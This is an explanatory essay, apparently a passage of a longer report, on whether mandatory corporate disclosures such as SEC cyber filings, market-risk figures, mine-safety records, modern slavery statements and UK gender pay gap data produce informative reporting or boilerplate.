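The companies disclosed more about systems and data. More than half described some disruption to their operations. Five reported that attackers had accessed data, and three of these described the data in their first filing. Four named or described the suspected attacker, but one of them blamed a foreign state and later had to correct its filing to say the attacker was a criminal group.

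Some of the shared wording was harmless. Cybersecurity Dive found that all of the first 12 filings used the word "incident" and all but two used "unauthorized". The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident contains both words.

In January 2024, SEC staff asked V.F. Corporation to describe the operations a cyberattack had affected and all of the attack's material impacts, including any harm to the company's reputation or vendor relationships. The company's amended filing gave more information about the attack but no additional material impacts.

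The best-known criticism comes from BreachRx, which sells software for responding to cyber incidents. Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later* reported BreachRx's count of 71 filings from 47 companies in roughly the first year. According to BreachRx, 52% of the filings contained only vague boilerplate about the incident, and 12 (16.9%) gave specific details of the material impact.

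BreachRx has a commercial interest in the subject, and its figures probably make the rule look worse than it was. The 52% are filings that gave no specifics about how the company was responding, but the SEC had decided not to require those specifics. Many of the filings also seem to fall outside Item 1.05, because Debevoise counted only 26 companies that had used it by February 2025. A company that voluntarily reports a minor attack has no material impact to describe. Still, Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) also concluded that companies gave only the bare minimum of detail.

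### Separating serious incidents from minor ones

Companies used Item 1.05 to report incidents that weren't material or that they hadn't finished assessing. The law firm Perkins Coie calls these "abundance of caution" filings. Companies may have feared that the SEC, which has brought cases over misleading cyber disclosures, would second-guess a decision not to report.

On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents. They could report others under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for "other events".

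Many companies did so. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had reported a new incident since April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. The Item 1.05 filings gave more detail than earlier ones about the affected systems and data, such as whether the data included sensitive personal information. Six of the 15 specified a material impact on the company's finances. Greenberg Traurig found no company that had done this before April 2024, although Debevoise had found one in an amendment.

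Some of the improvement comes from moving reports of minor incidents elsewhere, which raises the average quality of those that remain. That can't explain why the number of companies reporting a financial impact rose from at most one to six, but there are so few filings that a handful of unusually damaging attacks could account for the increase.

Amendments remained weak. They typically announced that operations had resumed and that the company had found no material impact. They didn't give the date the company learned the new facts, so readers couldn't check whether it had met the four-day deadline for amendments.

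SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five financial trade associations, reports that filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025, while cyber filings under Item 8.01 rose to about 50. The associations take this as evidence that Item 1.05 is unnecessary, but it may just mean that companies followed the guidance. Some companies may also use Item 8.01 because it doesn't prescribe what they must disclose. Filings under it are considerably shorter, and a company that is unsure whether an incident is material has a reason to choose the easier form.

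### Annual descriptions

Companies' annual descriptions resembled each other from the start. *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*, a survey by Handler, Lapitskaya and colleagues for the law firm Gibson Dunn, covers the first ones from 97 of the S&P 100 companies. The descriptions averaged 980 words, and two-thirds of the companies organized theirs into the same two parts as the rule.

| What the company disclosed | Share of the 97 companies |
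| --- | --- |
| It has ways of managing cyber risks from its suppliers | 100% |
| It uses outside assessors, consultants or auditors | 98% |
| It tests its readiness with audits, drills or exercises | 96% |
| Cyber risk is part of its overall risk management | 90% |
| It has a plan or procedures for responding to incidents | 87% |

These statements may all be true, but an investor can't use them to tell companies apart. Just over half of the companies also mentioned the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They wrote that their programs were "informed by" it or that they "leveraged" it, so a reader can't tell how much of it they follow.

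Companies also used similar wording to answer the rule's question about material effects. About 40% answered no in language that largely followed the rule. More than half of these added that they were "not aware" of such effects or did not believe there were any, and 44% warned that they could give no assurance about the future. Another 22% didn't answer the question in that section, though most of them referred readers to their risk factors.

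Handler and colleagues emphasize that the descriptions also varied a good deal. For example, some companies gave a security chief's previous job titles, while others mentioned only "various" past roles. Some disclosed facts the rule doesn't require, such as whether they had cyber insurance (26%) or directors with experience in information security (14%). The survey suggests this may be because Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on shareholder votes, grades companies on these points.

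By the end of November 2024, SEC staff had sent only five comment letters about the new section, two of them because a company had left it out. When staff asked another company how it had integrated cybersecurity into its overall risk management, the company replied that the processes were "well integrated" and agreed to give more detail in future.

Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied a much larger group, 3,440 descriptions from 10-Ks filed in 2024. They measured quality by length, redundancy and specificity. Quality varied with a company's size, financial performance, auditor, exposure to lawsuits and cyber risk, and the practices of its peers, but these factors explained only a moderate part of the variation.

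Past cyber incidents, known weaknesses in IT controls, and being a technology company made no detectable difference to how a company described its defenses. A company that has recently been through a serious attack presumably has more to write about them. It may leave this out deliberately, but readers then learn less from the description where the information would be most useful.

Companies at least wrote new descriptions rather than moving paragraphs from elsewhere in the 10-K. Even so, Haapamäki and Sihvonen found minimal response in share prices, earnings call discussions and downloads of the filings. As usual with such tests, this could mean either that the text contained little information or that investors already knew it. Industry experts thought the main benefit was getting companies to document their own processes, which tests of market reactions would miss.

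Companies have filed only three annual rounds of these descriptions. Both studies cover the first round, so they can show early convergence on common wording but not long-run drift. Beatty and colleagues used nine years of filings to detect the decline in risk factors.

### Events and processes compared

Investors respond to news of attacks. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite earlier research in which share prices typically fell after companies announced a breach, especially if they did so in an 8-K. The data vendor edgar.tools reports that shares fell in the five trading days after 41 of 61 Item 1.05 filings, with a median move of −2.4% across all 61. If rises and falls were equally likely, about 30 of the filings would have been followed by a fall. But even a vague filing can move the price by revealing that an attack took place, so a price reaction doesn't prove that the text was informative.

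Attacks also seem to make companies revise the cyber risk factors in their regular filings, even though past attacks had no detectable effect on how companies described their governance. In all 40 cases where edgar.tools could compare the risk factors before and after an incident, the company had made substantive changes, and 88% of the new versions mentioned the incident. These results may be unreliable, because edgar.tools found only one filing in 71 that named a specific attacker, while Debevoise found two in the first 100 days alone.

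Event-based reports are harder to copy than annual descriptions of governance, because an attack happens on particular dates and affects particular systems, while good governance is described in much the same way everywhere. But each company decides whether an incident is material, and therefore whether it must report it. The two kinds of report also come from different groups of companies, since thousands write annual descriptions and only a few dozen have reported incidents under Item 1.05.

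### The security objection

Companies and trade associations warned the SEC that detailed disclosures could help attackers. Reporting an ongoing attack might alert the intruder, and describing a weakness might attract new attackers to the company or to others that use the same supplier. Haapamäki and Sihvonen point out that this changes how to interpret vague disclosures. The harm from disclosing details comes from criminals rather than competitors, so a company that discloses little may be protecting itself sensibly. AI developers can make a similar argument about their safeguards.

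The SEC accepted part of the objection. It removed or narrowed much of what it had proposed to require, but refused to let companies wait to disclose an attack until they had contained it.

| Proposed disclosure | Final rule | What readers lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the incident is ongoing and whether the company has fixed the problem | Dropped | Whether the danger has passed |
| Whether anyone stole, altered or accessed data | No separate requirement; covered only if material | A yes or no in every incident report |
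| Efforts to prevent and detect attacks | Dropped | A basis for comparing defenses |
| Plans for continuing and recovering operations | Dropped | How well the company could withstand an attack |
| Whether past incidents led to changes | Dropped | Whether the company learned from them |
| How the company chooses and oversees suppliers | Only whether it has processes to oversee and identify these risks | How strict the checks are |

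The SEC also added an instruction to Item 1.05 that lets companies withhold technical details that would hamper their response to an incident. It declined to require companies to name their security contractors, again because doing so could make the companies more vulnerable.

The security argument is stronger for some of these cuts than for others. If a company discloses that it hasn't yet fixed a weakness, another attacker could exploit it. But a thief already knows that he has stolen the data, and the company may have to notify the affected customers anyway. A company could also disclose that it changed its procedures after an attack without explaining how its new defenses work. Asking companies whether they had made such changes might have revealed the differences between them that Haapamäki and Sihvonen looked for and didn't find.

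The SEC had reasons besides security for requiring so little in the final rule. Some investors and others wanted companies to quantify their cyber risks, but the SEC didn't require this because nobody had identified a suitable metric. It also rejected a fixed financial threshold for reporting incidents, since serious damage to a company's reputation might not show up in its accounts right away.

### Calls for repeal in 2026

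*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) invited suggestions by April 13 for cutting immaterial disclosure. In their letter, SIFMA and the four other associations asked the SEC to repeal both Item 1.05 and Item 106. They argued that the annual descriptions had converged, partly because companies copied their peers and adapted their internal processes to the rule. The descriptions still help attackers, they argued, for example by identifying officers whom a criminal could impersonate.

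These complaints are hard to reconcile, because a description that would fit any bank gives an attacker little help against a particular one, apart from details such as the names or roles of its officers. The associations have a better case against Item 1.05. They say that criminals have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay a ransom, and that meeting the disclosure deadline can take people away from containing an attack.

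The associations would rather report incidents confidentially to regulators. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that in June banking groups were still pressing the SEC to drop the incident rule while asking Congress to keep a law on confidential threat-sharing. Confidential reports may well help the authorities respond to attacks, but they don't inform investors. Without the rules, investors would again depend on the general requirements that the SEC found inadequate in 2023.

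The SEC had apparently not proposed changes to either item by early December. Its November proposal on pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would amend several other parts of Regulation S-K but not Item 106.

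## Does requiring specific facts and numbers work?

The SEC's cybersecurity rules mostly require companies to describe their processes, and the descriptions were much alike. To get better disclosures, a regulator can tell companies to be specific or list the facts they must give. A mining company told to be specific about safety can choose a flattering subject, such as the new training center at its Nevada mine. If the rule requires the number of safety violations inspectors found at each mine last year, the company has to report it even if it's embarrassing.

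### Telling companies to be specific

The SEC has discouraged generic risk factors since it first required them in the 10-K. Hope and colleagues recount that after the 2007–2009 financial crisis the agency again told companies to avoid risk factors "that can be applied to any firms", and its staff wrote to companies that had ignored the advice, such as Eagle Materials. Specificity still slipped between 2006 and 2011 in the researchers' sample, though it might have slipped further without the warnings.

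In 2020 the SEC amended its rule on risk factors. It changed "most significant" risks to "material" ones and required a summary of up to two pages when the section exceeds 15 pages. It also told companies to group their risks under headings and put any generic ones at the end, under "General Risk Factors".

None of these changes specifies a fact that a company has to disclose. The SEC replaced "most significant" with "material" to shorten the list of risks, but the change could easily lengthen it. "Most significant" implies a ranking, so a company with 40 material risks could have discussed only the ten worst. Under the new wording, it should discuss all 40.

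*SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis*, by Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, tracks 440 S&P 500 companies through their first three annual reports under the amendments. The review is a joint project of Deloitte and the University of Southern California.

| | Before the amendments | First year | Second year | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in pages | about 12 | about 13 | about 13.5 | about 13.5 |
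| Average number of risk factors | just over 31 | just over 31 | just under 31.5 | just over 31.5 |
| Companies that included a summary | | 22% | 24% | 24% |

The sections grew by about an eighth while the number of risk factors barely changed, so the average risk factor became roughly a tenth longer. Kingsley and colleagues attribute some of the growth to new risk factors on Covid-19 and climate. The average section length was flat in the third year, but 45% of companies still added pages, so others must have cut them.

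*A Content Analysis of the Modernization of Regulation S-K* (Swift and Colon, 2024) offers similar evidence. It compared the 10-Ks of 75 of the largest US companies for two years before and two years after the change. The risk sections became longer and more negative in tone, and they were no easier to read. Swift and Colon conclude that the amendment had the opposite of its intended effect, but their evidence doesn't establish that. The amendment took effect in November 2020, when the pandemic was giving every company more bad news to write about. The study has no comparison group of companies that the amendment didn't cover, so the risk sections might have grown even more without it.

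Swift and Colon read the filings and found that many companies had trimmed their risk sections to slightly under 15 pages, which exempted them from the summary required of longer sections. Companies over the limit could comply without cutting anything by adding a summary of a page or two.

The requirement to use headings was even easier to meet. The average company used five headings, often with broad labels such as "business" or "operations", and nearly 64% of companies used the same number in all three years. More than 75 companies put at least 20 risk factors under a single heading, and one put 44.

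Nearly a third of companies used the "General Risk Factors" heading, listing just under five risks there on average. Kingsley and colleagues treat this as a fault because the SEC discourages generic risks. But under the rule, companies that include such risks are supposed to use that heading, so these companies may have been more candid than the rest. The others presumably put their warnings about recruitment and natural disasters under different headings. They had a legal reason to do so, since courts give little weight to a warning that would apply to any company, and a company that labels a warning "general" comes close to admitting that it is one of these.

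The 2020 amendments also let companies shorten other parts of the 10-K. A company could update its earlier account of how the business had developed instead of writing a full one, and it could link to a description of its lawsuits instead of repeating it. Swift and Colon found that business descriptions got longer anyway and that the legal sections did not change significantly. The median legal section had only about 46 words, so many companies were probably already referring readers elsewhere, which makes the legal result less informative.

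In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (July 2026), Atkins said he had heard that some companies hesitate to remove old text, and that some include a disclosure simply because a competitor has it. The SEC can allow companies to write less, he said, but "we cannot force companies to take advantage of such conditions". Companies that are allowed to drop a warning may still fear being sued for omitting it.

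### Figures on market risk

Since 1997, the SEC has asked companies for figures on market risk, the possibility of losing money when interest rates, exchange rates or commodity prices move. Companies can present their exposure in Item 7A of the 10-K in three ways: a table of the amounts at stake, a sensitivity analysis (how much the company would lose if, say, the dollar rose by 10%), or value at risk (a loss the company expects to exceed only rarely over a given period).

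These figures can be tested against later share prices. If one company reports a large exposure to the dollar and another reports almost none, the first company's shares should react more when the dollar moves. Hope and colleagues summarize three studies, published between 1999 and 2004, which found that the disclosed exposures helped explain how strongly a company's shares later responded to interest rates, currencies and commodity prices. An investor who expects oil prices to fall could use such figures to decide which shares to sell, but could use hardly any sentence in a typical risk section that way.

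Linsmeier, Thornton and colleagues (2002), in *The effect of mandated market risk disclosures on trading volume sensitivity*, looked at trading instead of prices. When a currency jumps and investors don't know how much a company has at stake, they disagree about what its shares are now worth, and they trade. Good figures should reduce that disagreement, and so the trading. In the months after companies filed their first market-risk disclosures, trading in their shares became less sensitive to movements in interest rates, exchange rates and energy prices. This is a different sign of an informative filing from the one researchers usually use, which is more trading around the filing itself.

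The weaknesses of Item 7A come from what it lets companies leave out and what it lets them choose. The required figures cover financial instruments, and companies may exclude other positions. Suppose an oil producer uses futures contracts to fix the price of next year's output at $70 a barrel. If oil rises to $80, the company loses $10 a barrel on the futures and gains $10 on the oil itself, so the change in price hardly affects it. But a figure that covers only the futures would show the company losing money when oil rises. The figure may be accurate, but a reader who relies on it will misjudge the company's risk. Hope and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Sribunnak and Wong which found that the permitted exclusions made the figures less useful.

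The choice of method causes a different problem. If daily changes are independent and follow a bell curve, then:

value at risk = z × daily volatility × √(number of days) × size of the position

Here z depends on how often the company expects to lose more than its value at risk. It is about 1.645 for 5% of the time and 2.326 for 1%. Suppose a company holds $100 million in a foreign currency with a daily volatility of 1%. Its value at risk is about $1.6 million using the 5% standard over one day, and about $7.4 million using the 1% standard over ten days. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one makes the company look less risky in its annual report.

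It's unclear how often companies pick their assumptions for that reason. But analysts can use the table to calculate the other two measures themselves, with the same assumptions for every company. They can't recover the underlying amounts from a single value-at-risk figure. This suggests that a regulator should ask for the raw quantities where it can and leave the modeling to readers.

### Mine-safety records

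In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Inspectors had cited the mine for more than 600 safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. A senator from West Virginia then added a provision to the Dodd-Frank Act that requires public companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports.

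The provision leaves companies very little to decide. Crowell & Moring's *Mine Safety Disclosures to the SEC* (2014) lists what they must report for each mine, including the number of serious violations, "imminent danger" orders and deaths, total proposed fines, and pending legal actions by type. Companies can't combine the figures for several mines. They must report a violation even if they consider it immaterial or the regulator later withdrew the citation, though they can explain this in a footnote.

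A company that receives an imminent danger order from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must also file an 8-K within four business days of receiving it. For a cyberattack, the four days begin only when the company decides that the event is material.

MSHA already published all of these records on its website. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) used this to separate the effect of putting facts in a financial report from the effect of making them public. They compared mines whose owners file with the SEC, and so had to include the records in their financial reports, with mines whose owners don't. Inspectors visited both groups and MSHA published the records of both, so a general tightening of safety rules after the explosion should have affected them alike.

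Safety improved more at the mines covered by the provision. Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries by 13%, in a study of 151 SEC-registered owners that Woody describes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. The improvement came with a 0.9% loss of labor productivity, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*

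Two findings make it less likely that managers improved the reported numbers without making the mines safer. Citations fell per inspection hour, which is harder to explain by fewer or shorter inspections. Injuries also fell, and Crowell & Moring's list includes deaths but not other injuries, so managers who only wanted a better-looking filing had less reason to reduce those injuries.

The pressure seems to have come from investors. Chicago Booth reports that when a company disclosed a safety citation in an 8-K as well as on MSHA's website, the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points more negative than when the citation appeared only on the website. After imminent danger orders, mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much if the company had filed an 8-K, and funds that invest on social grounds reacted especially strongly. Many investors apparently didn't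 know about the website or found its data hard to use.

The study compares numbers in a financial report with the same numbers on a government website, so it does not show that numbers work better than prose. A paragraph about a company's commitment to safety would probably have had much less effect in the report, but nobody tested that.

The result may also be specific to the companies involved. Gilje and Wittry found in *Is Public Equity Deadly?* that safety at coal mines deteriorated sharply when public companies owned them, mostly at the mines where productivity rose most. If the mines covered by the provision started out more dangerous than they needed to be, their owners had cheap improvements available that other companies might not have. Woody objects that the provision leaves out every mine whose owner isn't registered with the SEC. That exclusion limits how much the provision can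 help miners, but it also provided a comparison group.

Companies report the total number of citations for each mine, whereas the researchers divided citations by inspection hours. A large mine that inspectors visit every week can therefore look worse than a small, dangerous one that they rarely see, and the filing doesn't give the hours a reader would need to correct for this.

### Letting companies skip the list

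In his July speech, Atkins said that a few of the more than 100 letters on reforming Regulation S-K had asked for a "materiality overlay", which would let companies omit any listed item they consider immaterial. Some wanted exceptions, such as for executive pay. Atkins said the idea may be helpful, since no list can suit every company and facts that matter today may not matter later.

Letting companies leave out immaterial violations would cut some useless text, but it would also make a blank ambiguous. When a company must report all its violations, a zero means that inspectors found none. If it may omit immaterial ones, a blank could mean no violations, or thirty that the company's lawyers didn't consider important. The mine-safety list probably won't change in this way, because Congress wrote it into the Dodd-Frank Act and the SEC can't repeal a statute. A law firm's list of possible reforms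 on Mondaq includes moving the records out of quarterly reports and into a separate filing. That could weaken their effect even if every number stayed the same, because their location seems to have mattered a lot.

### Which facts resist drift

Hope and colleagues cite Schrand and Elliott (1998), who observed that risk disclosures are hard to judge because later events don't settle whether they were complete and accurate. For example, no later event can prove a company wrong for warning of "adverse economic conditions". A required fact can avoid this problem if the rule defines its unit and method and if later evidence can contradict it.

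| Required fact | Unit | Who sets the method | What can contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety violations | Violations at each mine | The rule and the regulator | The regulator's own records |
| Market risk | Usually dollars | The company, within limits | Share prices and losses when markets move |
| Long-range climate costs | Dollars | Largely the company | Little, for many years |

The rows also seem to be in order of quality. SEC staff found little to criticize in the mine-safety disclosures, according to Crowell & Moring. In one case they noticed that a fine in a company's table was smaller than the figure on MSHA's website, and the company explained that MSHA had assessed the fine in two different years. The market-risk figures were informative but incomplete. Companies' voluntary estimates of climate impact included placeholders such as "1".

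When a rule defines the unit and method, a company can't easily copy its answer from a competitor or from last year's report, because the honest answer is usually different. The later check matters for companies that would rather give a dishonest answer. This argument rests mostly on reasoning about how such facts work. The market-risk studies date from the rule's first decade, and neither they nor the mine-safety study covered a long enough period to measure drift toward boilerplate.

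Mine safety is also an unusually favorable case, because federal inspectors were already collecting the facts. For most risks, a regulator would have to rely on the company's own count or pay someone to check it. The regulator would also have to choose the right thing to count. Hours of safety training, for example, can be counted and checked against records, but they are weak evidence of whether a mine's roof will hold.

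## Do templates and standard data fields help?

A list of required facts specifies what a company must disclose, but the company can still bury those facts in its prose. A template is a fixed set of questions or data fields that every reporting company must complete, so it also specifies where each answer goes and what form it takes. Suppose a rule requires manufacturers to report serious injuries at each factory. Without a template, a reader has to search 200 pages to confirm that the Ohio factory's figure is missing. In a table with one row per factory, the blank is obvious. The reader can also compare the table with a competitor's or last year's, and software can make the same comparisons for thousands of companies.

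How much a template helps depends on the type of answer each field asks for. Numbers ("serious injuries: 14") are easy to compare. Answers to closed questions ("Do you train staff in emergency procedures?") are too, though a company could answer yes whether it runs monthly drills or only puts up a poster. With free-text answers ("Describe your approach to safety"), readers can tell at a glance only whether the company wrote something.

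### Tagged numbers in US financial reports

In 2009 the SEC required public companies to start filing their financial reports in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). In this format, each figure carries a machine-readable tag that identifies what it measures, its period and its currency. Software can then collect, say, total liabilities on December 31, 2010 from every company that reports them. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in publicly held shares, went first. For the first year they tagged each figure in the main financial statements but tagged each footnote as a single block. After that they had to tag every number in the footnotes too.

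The largest companies published more numbers when they began detailed tagging, even though the SEC required no new information and publishing fewer would have saved them work. Blankespoor (2012), in *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, counted the numbers in the footnotes of 13,969 annual reports for the financial years 2006 to 2010. The largest companies added about 135 numbers each, or 7% of their average count. Companies that had not yet started detailed tagging showed no comparable increase.

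Blankespoor attributes the increase to companies expecting more scrutiny. When few people read the footnotes, a company gains little by adding detail and risks little by leaving it out. Omissions are easier to spot once software can compare the same footnote across ten competitors. Consistent with this explanation, companies that are hard to understand from summary figures, such as those in several industries, added about 160 numbers, while simpler companies added about 80. Companies followed by many analysts or owned largely by institutions, whose readers could already handle footnotes, added about half as many as the rest.

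Blankespoor (2019) accepts in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* that a count of numbers is a poor measure of their quality. Some companies may have filled blank table cells with zeros, because tags are easier to reuse when every cell has a value. But when she ignored zeros, companies that had started detailed tagging still added about 125 more numbers than the others. The tagging companies were also far larger than the comparison group, but she again found an increase when she compared them with matched companies. The types of footnote that grew suggest that both regulators and other readers were monitoring the reports.

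This is good evidence that a machine-readable format can lead companies to disclose more figures. But it comes from accounting, where standard definitions already existed and many people had a financial stake in what was reported.

### Modern slavery statements in Australia and Canada

UK companies have been free to ignore the six topics suggested for their modern slavery statements. Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 requires businesses with annual revenue of at least A$100 million to address set criteria, and the government publishes their statements on a register. Canada's law, under which companies first reported in 2024, also has compulsory topics, and companies complete an online questionnaire when they submit their reports. Public Safety Canada's *2024 Annual Report to Parliament* (2024) describes the questionnaire as a way to collect the required information and measure progress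 from year to year. Australian statements and Canadian reports are still free text.

Compulsory topics do get more coverage. For *AIMSCheck* (Bora, Arodi and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled every sentence in 50 statements from each country by topic.

| Statements with at least one sentence on the topic | Australia | Canada | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply chains | 96% | 90% | 75% |
| Risks of modern slavery | 92% | 96% | 55% |
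| Steps to reduce the risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whether those steps work | 86% | 84% | 69% |
| Remedies for harm | 50% | 82% | 45% |

With so few statements, a gap of several points could be chance, but the gap on risks is much too large for that. More companies probably addressed remedies in Canada because the law there has an unusual, narrower provision that also requires them to report what they have done for vulnerable families who lost income because of measures against forced labor.

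Nearly every Canadian company seems to write about risk, but one sentence is a low bar, and few companies name a specific risk. KPMG's *Fighting modern slavery in Canadian supply chains* (2024) found that 90% of companies identified no specific supply chain risks in the first year of reporting. A fifth of the companies that bought goods abroad declined to give any information about where the goods came from. KPMG considered that these reports still met the law's requirements. According to the Allard School of Law, researchers later used AI to score more than a thousand Canadian filings for specificity. The average score was 36%, and one of the researchers called most of the filings "boilerplate".

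Some of the questionnaire's answers were useful and others were not. In 2025, 96.9% of reporting organizations said they had policies on responsible business conduct, which barely distinguishes one from another. But only 50% said they assessed whether their policies worked (Evidencity, *Canada’s 2025 forced labor supply chain report*, 2025), whereas Bora and colleagues found a sentence on effectiveness in 84% of Canadian statements. The samples differ, and a sentence such as "we have not yet measured our progress" would count toward the 84%. Still, organizations seem to have made admissions in response to a closed question that are hard to see in their prose.

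Australian statements were also incomplete, even though the topics were compulsory. Human Trafficking Search's *Paper Promises* found that companies addressed 59% of the criteria on average in the first year, and that 23% addressed all of them. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Broken Promises* (2022) found that 34% addressed them all by the second year, but that companies had not fulfilled 56% of the commitments in their first statements. Readers could check those commitments because companies had published them.

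First-year statements from the 200 largest listed companies averaged 15.4 points out of 41 for quality. ACSI's *Moving from paper to practice* describes most of the companies as joining a "race to the middle", trying to satisfy the law without disclosing more than their main peers. A public register makes this easier because a company's lawyers can read its competitors' statements there.

Australia still compares fairly well with the UK. In an analysis by Walk Free and WikiRate, 36% of Australian companies met the minimum requirements, compared with 20% of UK statements (Procurement and Supply's *Australia’s modern slavery laws are failing, according to new research*). Australia's result is more impressive if the researchers used the legal minimum in each country, because a UK statement needs only formalities such as a director's signature. More recently, Australia's Anti-Slavery Commissioner,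 Chris Evans, praised progress among the top listed companies but complained that hundreds of others had poor or missing statements (Procurement and Supply's *Modern slavery reporting shows overall improvement, but some issues persist*).

As in the UK, a register alone doesn't show which companies should have filed but didn't. Canadian filings fell from 5,795 to 4,313 in the second year, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from Public Safety Canada's 2025 report to Parliament* (2025). Some companies may have learned that the law didn't apply to them, and others may have stopped filing even though it did.

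Putting free text in one place doesn't make it easy to analyze either. Bora and colleagues note that WikiRate took more than eight years to gather annotations for 3,500 of an estimated 80,000 statements worldwide. They trained language models to find the relevant sentences, but the models struggled to separate closely related topics. The researchers say the lack of a template makes the task harder. In 2025 Australia, Canada and the UK issued a joint template, but companies don't have to use it.

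### The UK gender pay gap

Since 2018, private employers in Great Britain with at least 250 employees have had to publish the same set of figures each year on their own websites and on a government site. The best known is the median gap in hourly pay:

median gap = (men's median − women's median) / men's median

If the median man earns £20 an hour and the median woman earns £18, the median pay gap is 10%. Employers also report the mean gap, the median and mean gaps in bonuses, the shares of men and women who receive a bonus, and the percentage of women in each quarter of the pay range.

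Few employers would have published their gender pay gap voluntarily. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey from before the law in which a third of firms had ever calculated their gap and 3% had published it. Once publication was compulsory, most employers met the first deadline, and by 2024–25 only about 5% were late (HRreview, *Gender pay gap ‘largely unchanged’ as most UK employers report disparities*).

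Publication seems to have narrowed the gender pay gap, though probably not in the way its supporters hoped. Blundell and colleagues compared employees of firms just above and just below the 250-employee threshold, before and after reporting began. In the firms that had to report, the gap fell by about 3 percentage points from 16%, a 19% reduction. This was because men's pay grew more slowly, ending up 2.9% lower than it would otherwise have been, while women's pay did not rise detectably.

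That estimate is based on people who stayed with the same employer. When the researchers allowed for people joining and leaving, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The effect may also be limited to smaller firms. A second study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (2021), found that the gap narrowed between the first and second years of reporting only in firms with 250 to 499 employees. The average of employers' published median gaps stayed between 12% and 13% from 2017–18 to 2022–23.

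It's unclear how much of the effect came from readers being able to compare employers. If comparison were the main pressure, the employers with the largest pay gaps should have improved most, but Blundell and colleagues found little evidence of this. Public attention may have mattered more. Employers with larger gaps ranked slightly lower in surveys of their reputation, and firms that spent more on advertising appeared to respond more strongly, though that difference was not statistically significant. These results don't show that prescribed figures changed pay more than a written account would have, because the firms in the control group published nothing.

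### Errors in the figures

Prescribed figures can be wrong, but some errors are easy to catch because the figures must be consistent with each other. If a company has 200 men and 200 women, and women hold 60% of the jobs in the better-paid half, then 120 women and 80 men earn above the company's midpoint. More than half the women are above it and more than half the men are below it, so the women's median pay must be at least as high as the men's. If the company reports a median pay gap in favor of men, readers can tell without seeing the payroll that at least one of its figures is wrong.

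The statistician Nigel Marriott used checks like this to estimate that between 9% and 17% of the first year's data was wrong (Mondaq's *An estimated one in six employers have misreported their gender pay gap*). The *Financial Times* found sixteen companies that reported a gap of exactly zero on both the mean and the median, which is very unlikely (Palmer's *Investigation finds companies are reporting “statistically improbably” gender pay gaps*). After the newspaper asked about the figures, one company changed its median gap from zero to 76.5%. The regulator now also looks for impossible or "too perfect" figures, and in 2025 it wrote to 42 employers about accuracy (Lewis Silkin's *Gender pay gap reporting enforcement* (2026)). Officials have no similar test for whether a paragraph about "our commitment to fair pay" is misleading.

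Many of the errors were probably innocent. In *The effectiveness of gender pay gap reporting* (2019), Marriott told Parliament's Treasury Committee that official guidance on calculating a median was ambiguous, and that one finance company had used the midpoint between its highest and lowest pay. Neither he nor the other witness on his panel, former *Financial Times* business editor Sarah Gordon, knew of any deliberate misreporting.

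But Marriott explained how a dishonest company could make its gender pay gap disappear without breaking the rules. Suppose 300 people earn £12 an hour and 300 earn £40, and women make up 80% of the lower-paid workers and 20% of the higher-paid ones. The company's median gap is 70%. If one legal entity employs the lower-paid workers and another employs the rest, each reports a gap of zero. Companies in a corporate group must report separately and don't have to publish a combined figure. Gordon said this makes large employers' figures hard to interpret even when they aren't trying to hide a gap. BAE Systems, for example, reported as seven separate units.

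Accurate figures can also look more precise than they are. Marriott calculated that for an employer with 300 staff, 90% of them of one sex, the margin of error in the gender pay gap could be 35 to 45 pence in the pound. A fall in such an employer's gap from 20% to 12% may only reflect a few people changing jobs.

### The case against templates

Critics mainly complain that templates encourage box-ticking, freeze today's understanding of a problem, and spread identical prose. The evidence supports each complaint for some kinds of template but not for others.

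Box-ticking is mostly a problem with closed questions that have an obviously respectable answer. Almost every Canadian organization claimed to have a responsible-conduct policy, just as companies on the UK's modern slavery registry claimed to cover nearly all six topics. The same could happen with action plans, a new addition to pay gap reporting. Since April 2026, employers have been able to publish a plan by choosing at least two of 18 government-approved actions (*Set targets to improve gender representation*). The plans are due to become compulsory in spring 2027, subject to legislation, according to the government's *Action plans* page. An employer could pick the two easiest actions every year. One of the 18 is to set targets for women's representation, and readers will learn much more if the employer also publishes the target and the result.

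The second complaint also applies to numbers. The pay gap calculations leave out partners in law and accounting firms, who are often the best paid. Gordon pointed this out in 2019, along with the lack of separate figures for part-time staff, and partners were still excluded in Blundell and colleagues' 2024 account. Under pressure from clients, accounting firms had voluntarily published figures that included partners, but Gordon said law firms had not. Once a form exists, most companies have little reason to go beyond it. In Canada, researchers partly blame weak reports on official guidance that is much less comprehensive than the law, according to CJME.

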